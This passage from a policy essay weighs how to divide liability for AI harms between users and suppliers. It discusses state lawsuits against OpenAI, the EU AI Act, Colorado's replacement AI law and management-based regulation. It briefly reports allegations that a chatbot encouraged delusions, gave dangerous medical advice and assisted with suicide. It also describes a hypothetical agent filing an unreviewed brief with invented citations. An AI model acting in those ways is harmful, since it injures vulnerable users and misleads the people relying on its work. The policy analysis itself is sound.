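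### Consumers who are themselves harmed

Sometimes the user is the victim. Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (October 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida sued in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. According to the complaints, the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections".

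If the allegations are true, a duty to verify outputs would not have protected these users. Someone with a delusion cannot reliably judge whether a chatbot is reinforcing it, so the duty would only make them responsible for their own injury.

Suppliers often answer such claims by pointing to their disclaimers. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit and received a false statement that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The journalist soon found that this was untrue and did not publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact. The court also found no negligence and no damages.

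The disclaimer was reasonable in that case because the journalist knew the tool made mistakes and could check its answers. It is a much weaker defence against a claim by a child's parents. A general warning doesn't identify which answer is wrong, so a user who can't check the answers has to either ignore the warning or stop using the tool.

Colorado has instead put duties on the supplier. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, a law passed in May 2026 requires chatbot operators to estimate users' ages and adopt procedures for conversations about suicide and self-harm. It also forbids them to present a chatbot's output as equivalent to a licensed professional's services. The law takes effect in January 2027.

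### Users who want the harm

A malicious user already has the output he wants, so the law can only punish him or make the tool less likely to help. Punishment deters some people and stops others from offending again. It is least useful when a single act could kill thousands of people, or when the user expects to die or escape.

Supporters of controls on models argue, as *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* explains, that measures taken during training and before release can reduce the risks of later uses. Howard objects that such controls restrict everyone. Both sides have a point, and the right choice depends on how bad the harm would be, whether anyone could undo it, and how much the restriction would hinder honest users. A filter that blocks fake nudes of real people hardly hinders honest users, while one that blocked every question about viruses would obstruct doctors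 and students.

### Agents that act without review

With an AI agent, the user sets a goal and the agent chooses how to reach it. The agent can bring in other AI systems, make payments and send documents. Suppose a law firm tells an agent to get a brief filed by midnight, and the agent researches, writes and files it overnight without anyone reviewing it. If the brief cites invented cases, the firm is still responsible for them, even though nobody had a chance to remove them.

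Regulators have generally refused to accept an AI system's independence as an excuse. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used a scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The tax authority argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument because an organisation that chooses to use such a system is responsible for its results.

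This gives victims someone to hold responsible, but Reed and colleagues warn that it can also leave users liable for risks they cannot understand or control. They argue that reviewing an agent's decisions afterwards is not enough, and that organisations need technical limits on what it can do. The law firm could let the agent prepare the filing but require a lawyer to submit it. A company could let its purchasing agent spend up to $100 without approval. Users can set these controls on the tool if the supplier has built them in.

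### Small errors that matter in total

Some errors are too rare for any one user to recognise as a pattern. Suppose a benefits office uses AI to summarise 100,000 applications, and 0.5% of the summaries leave out evidence that would have changed the decision. That affects 500 people. An official who handles 1,000 files would see about five of these errors and might reasonably treat each as an isolated mistake. If most of the 500 had sent handwritten letters, only someone comparing files across the whole office would find the cause.

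In Yorke's experiment with parliamentary questions, the five most common topics stayed the same across all eight setups of the model, but the top two swapped places in three of them. A minister asking for the public's main concern could have got either answer, depending on the setup, and nobody would have seen the problem by reading a single question.

Sending doubtful answers to a person doesn't reliably solve this. When Yorke applied the same confidence threshold to each setup, the share of answers that would have gone to human review ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%. An organisation that relies on totals therefore needs to check a random sample, including high-confidence answers, and compare error rates between groups.

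### What tool controls leave uncovered

Tool controls also leave gaps, because a sound tool can do harm when the wrong person uses it or when it is used for the wrong task. For example, the FDA has not authorised the eye-screening software IDx-DR for judging whether a patient's known retinopathy is getting worse. If a clinic used it for that, the software could work exactly as tested and still mislead the doctor, and only a duty on the clinic would address that mistake.

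A general-purpose tool makes this harder, because its supplier may never have intended or tested the use that causes harm. An employer can paste 200 job applications into an ordinary chatbot and ask for the best ten. Certifying specialist hiring software would not affect this employer, and might encourage others to switch to the cheaper chatbot.

Controls on suppliers can also fail to cover tools that organisations build for themselves. A licence requirement for selling hiring software does not apply to a bank that writes its own and never sells it, although the bank may reject more applicants than many of a supplier's customers combined.

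Other gaps come from attaching a rule to one type of business. Reed and colleagues describe how Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, could investigate whether the social network X had protected its users from illegal AI-generated images, but could not investigate the standalone Grok service for creating such images.

### How the EU divides the work

The EU's AI Act places most of its duties on suppliers of high-risk systems, such as those used for hiring and credit scoring. Under Article 16, a supplier must meet the Act's requirements on risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight, correct faults, and complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the supplier carries out this assessment itself, which provides less assurance than an independent test.

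Article 26 covers professional users. Reed and colleagues identify five main duties:

1. Follow the supplier's instructions.
2. Give competent, trained people the job of overseeing the system.
3. Make sure the input data is good enough.
4. Monitor the system and keep its logs.
5. Suspend use if there is reason to think the system may present a risk.

This division makes sense for a bank that buys credit-scoring software. The supplier can test the software on a wide range of applicants, while the bank knows whether its income records are up to date. If rejections double in one town after an update, the bank will see it before the supplier does.

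Reed and colleagues regard most of these as duties to take care, but the duty to suspend as absolute. That absolute duty has a weakness, because a bank that rarely checks its results will rarely have a reason to suspend the software. Reed and colleagues warn that minimal monitoring lets an organisation claim ignorance. A regulator could reduce the problem by specifying how often users must check and what they must compare.

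Under Article 25, a user takes on the supplier's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The employer who ranks applicants with a general chatbot could therefore become the supplier of a high-risk hiring system. The chatbot's original supplier normally has to provide information, but it does not have to hand over its documentation if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The employer could then have all of a supplier's duties without the knowledge needed to perform them. This risk gives employers who know about Article 25 a strong reason not to use the chatbot for hiring.

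An organisation that builds a high-risk system for its own use counts as a supplier under the Act, so the bank with in-house software is covered.

Article 50's transparency duties also cover many AI systems that are not high-risk. Suppliers must make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious, and must mark generated content so that software can detect it. Users must disclose deepfakes. Anyone who uses AI to write published text on matters of public interest must say so, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Publishers can therefore either check the text or label it, much as aircraft companies can either check a tool's output or qualify the tool.

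The Act leaves regulation of the lawyer with 30 citations largely to her own profession. It classes AI that helps judges research the law as high-risk, but not the same kind of tool when it is sold to lawyers. Article 50 may require the supplier to tell her that she is using AI, but it does not require the supplier to make sure that the cases the tool cites are real.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that the amendment that banned nudification apps also postponed the high-risk duties. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

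Reed and colleagues make the more basic criticism that the Act prescribes so many processes that compliance can become box-ticking. A regulator can confirm that a company completed each process and still not know whether the system is safe. A process that suits credit scoring may also work poorly for other uses.

### What Colorado kept and what it dropped

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* explains that the new law leaves out the old one's duty of reasonable care, risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to concerns about overregulation, which also prompted the EU's delay.

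The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers AI that materially influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and education. Suppliers must tell users the tool's purpose and known limitations, how to review its output and when an update matters. Users must tell people that they use such a tool and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain the part it played. The person affected can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review.

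| | EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| **Supplier's main duty** | Manage risks and assess the system before sale | Give users information about the tool |
| **User's main duty** | Oversee the system and suspend it if it may be dangerous | Inform people, explain decisions and offer a review |
| **Tool built in-house** | Builder has both sets of duties | Builder has only the user's duties |
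| **General chatbot used for hiring** | Employer may become the supplier | Employer probably covered, chatbot's supplier probably not |
| **Start** | December 2027 or August 2028 | January 2027 |

Colorado's definition of a meaningful review is a good model for an output duty. The reviewer must be trained, have the power to overturn the decision, consider the original evidence and not simply default to the system's answer. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the tool's limits and the main factors behind its output. But the review happens only as far as it is "commercially reasonable", and only if the person affected asks for it. An applicant who doesn't realise that the software misread her record may never ask.

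The law also excludes tools that people use solely to summarise or organise information for human review. This spares offices a lot of paperwork over harmless uses, but it would probably exempt the benefits office whose summaries omit evidence.

For discrimination claims, Colorado divides responsibility according to fault. A supplier is liable only if the customer used the tool in a way the supplier intended, advertised or agreed to. In general, neither side can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other. This stops a large supplier from passing its liability to small customers through its terms of service.

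Dividing liability can leave victims without full compensation. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the employer 60% at fault and a bankrupt supplier 40%. The law itself does not make the employer pay the supplier's share, so she receives only $60,000 unless another law does. New Zealand's rule for leaking homes instead left councils with most of the bill.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* puts the maximum penalty at $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, companies generally get 60 days to correct a violation first, if it can be corrected. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs 0.4 of a full-time employee. One person working two days a week cannot inspect many employers, so enforcement will depend heavily on complaints, as it did in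 New York City.

Byte Back (2026) reports that draft rules published in August would extend duties to companies in the middle of the supply chain and define human review more precisely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) says that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the law.

### Making each company manage its own risks

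In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) propose a broader division of duties, in which companies that develop AI and companies that use it would each have to follow a management-based rule. Regulators or outside auditors would supervise them. Coglianese and Crum call this a leash because it allows movement but someone has to hold it. They argue that AI has too many uses, and changes too fast, for a regulator to write fixed rules for every use.

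Under this approach, the supplier of a legal research tool would have to find out when the tool invents or omits cases, and a law firm would have to plan its own checks. Coglianese and Crum suggest deciding whether a system needs such duties by asking whether the law would regulate a person doing the same task and how much harm the AI could do at worst. By these criteria, a system that recommends films would rarely need them.

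They accept some fixed rules alongside the plans. An AI-assisted brake should pass the same performance test as any other brake, and a regulator could require chatbots to offer a crisis line when someone asks how to harm themselves. They think performance tests suit narrow tools like the brake much better than general-purpose models.

The main objection is that companies will treat plans as paperwork. Coglianese and Crum concede that this may happen unless someone audits them. There is already some evidence of it in Ofcom's review of the first risk assessments under the UK's online safety law, which Reed and colleagues cite. Many companies left out important information and did not make clear who was responsible. American meat plants had similar problems with their hazard plans, although the evidence from toxic chemicals shows that planning can still reduce harm.

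Reed and colleagues add that nobody can foresee everything an autonomous agent might do, so planning for it is largely informed guesswork. That is a good reason to limit the agent's powers, but planning is still necessary because somebody has to decide the limits.

Auditors could reduce the paperwork problem by asking for results they can repeat. For example, a firm's plan could report that in March it planted 20 false citations in internal drafts and reviewers caught 17. An auditor can repeat that test and the firm can try to improve the result, whereas a statement that "our lawyers carefully review all AI output" is nearly worthless. The supplier's plan should also produce information for the firm's plan. Colorado requires suppliers to pass on known limitations but no longer requires users to have a risk-management programme, so a firm can receive a list of the tool's weaknesses without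 acting on it.

### Dividing the duties for four tools

The right mix of duties on users and suppliers depends on who can check the output, who can pay for the harm, whether anyone can test the tool, and how bad a failure would be.

| | Legal drafting assistant | Diagnostic aid | Image generator | Frontier model with dangerous biological knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can check?** | Lawyers can check citations; people without lawyers often can't | A doctor, if another test can confirm the result | The user, but a malicious one won't | Nobody, if the user wants the harm |
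| **Who can pay?** | Suppliers and insured lawyers; rarely people without lawyers | Usually the hospital, the supplier or their insurers | Large suppliers; often not small websites or users | Nobody, for the worst outcomes |
| **Can anyone test it?** | Easily for invented cases, poorly for omissions | Yes, for one defined task | Accuracy is beside the point, but testers can try to get past the filters | Partly; no test can prove that it will never help |
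| **What if the rule fails?** | A lost case or wasted costs, often correctable | Injury or death, sometimes before anyone notices | Images spread and are hard to remove | Possibly mass deaths, with no way to recall released weights |
| **Resulting mix** | Duty on signers, automatic checks at filing, published error rates, and built-in citation checks in products for the public | Authorisation for a stated purpose, then monitoring by the hospital | Required safeguards, criminal penalties for users and removal duties for hosts | Testing and access controls before release, strict limits on releasing weights |

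An AI legal assistant needs different rules for different customers. A supplier can reasonably expect a lawyer to open each case the assistant cites, but can't expect that of a tenant with a free account. Courts could also reduce the supplier's liability when a lawyer skipped a check that would have found the error, provided the courts can tell what she did.

For the diagnostic aid, the hospital should test doctors and software together, since a doctor may do worse with wrong advice than with none. If no other test can confirm what the software finds, the evidence has to be gathered before the software is used, and the supplier should bear more of the liability.

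An image generator is an example of a tool that may need several rules. Most of its users are harmless, but a few want to hurt someone, and the person depicted may not know about the image until it has spread. Safeguards in the tool stop casual abuse, while criminal law can apply to someone who bypasses them or runs an unfiltered model at home.

Frontier models are the clearest case for controlling the tool. Suppose a supplier is worth $500 billion and a pandemic caused with its model would do $10 trillion of harm. Even if the supplier were certain to be sued, it could pay only 5% of the damage, so liability would give it far too little reason to be careful. Restricting the model would also hinder vaccine researchers, who need some of the same knowledge as someone trying to cause a pandemic. A supplier could give verified laboratories more access than the public, and companies that make DNA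 to order could screen their orders. Howard's warning about concentrating power in a few companies is still a good reason to limit such strict controls to models whose dangers someone has tested.
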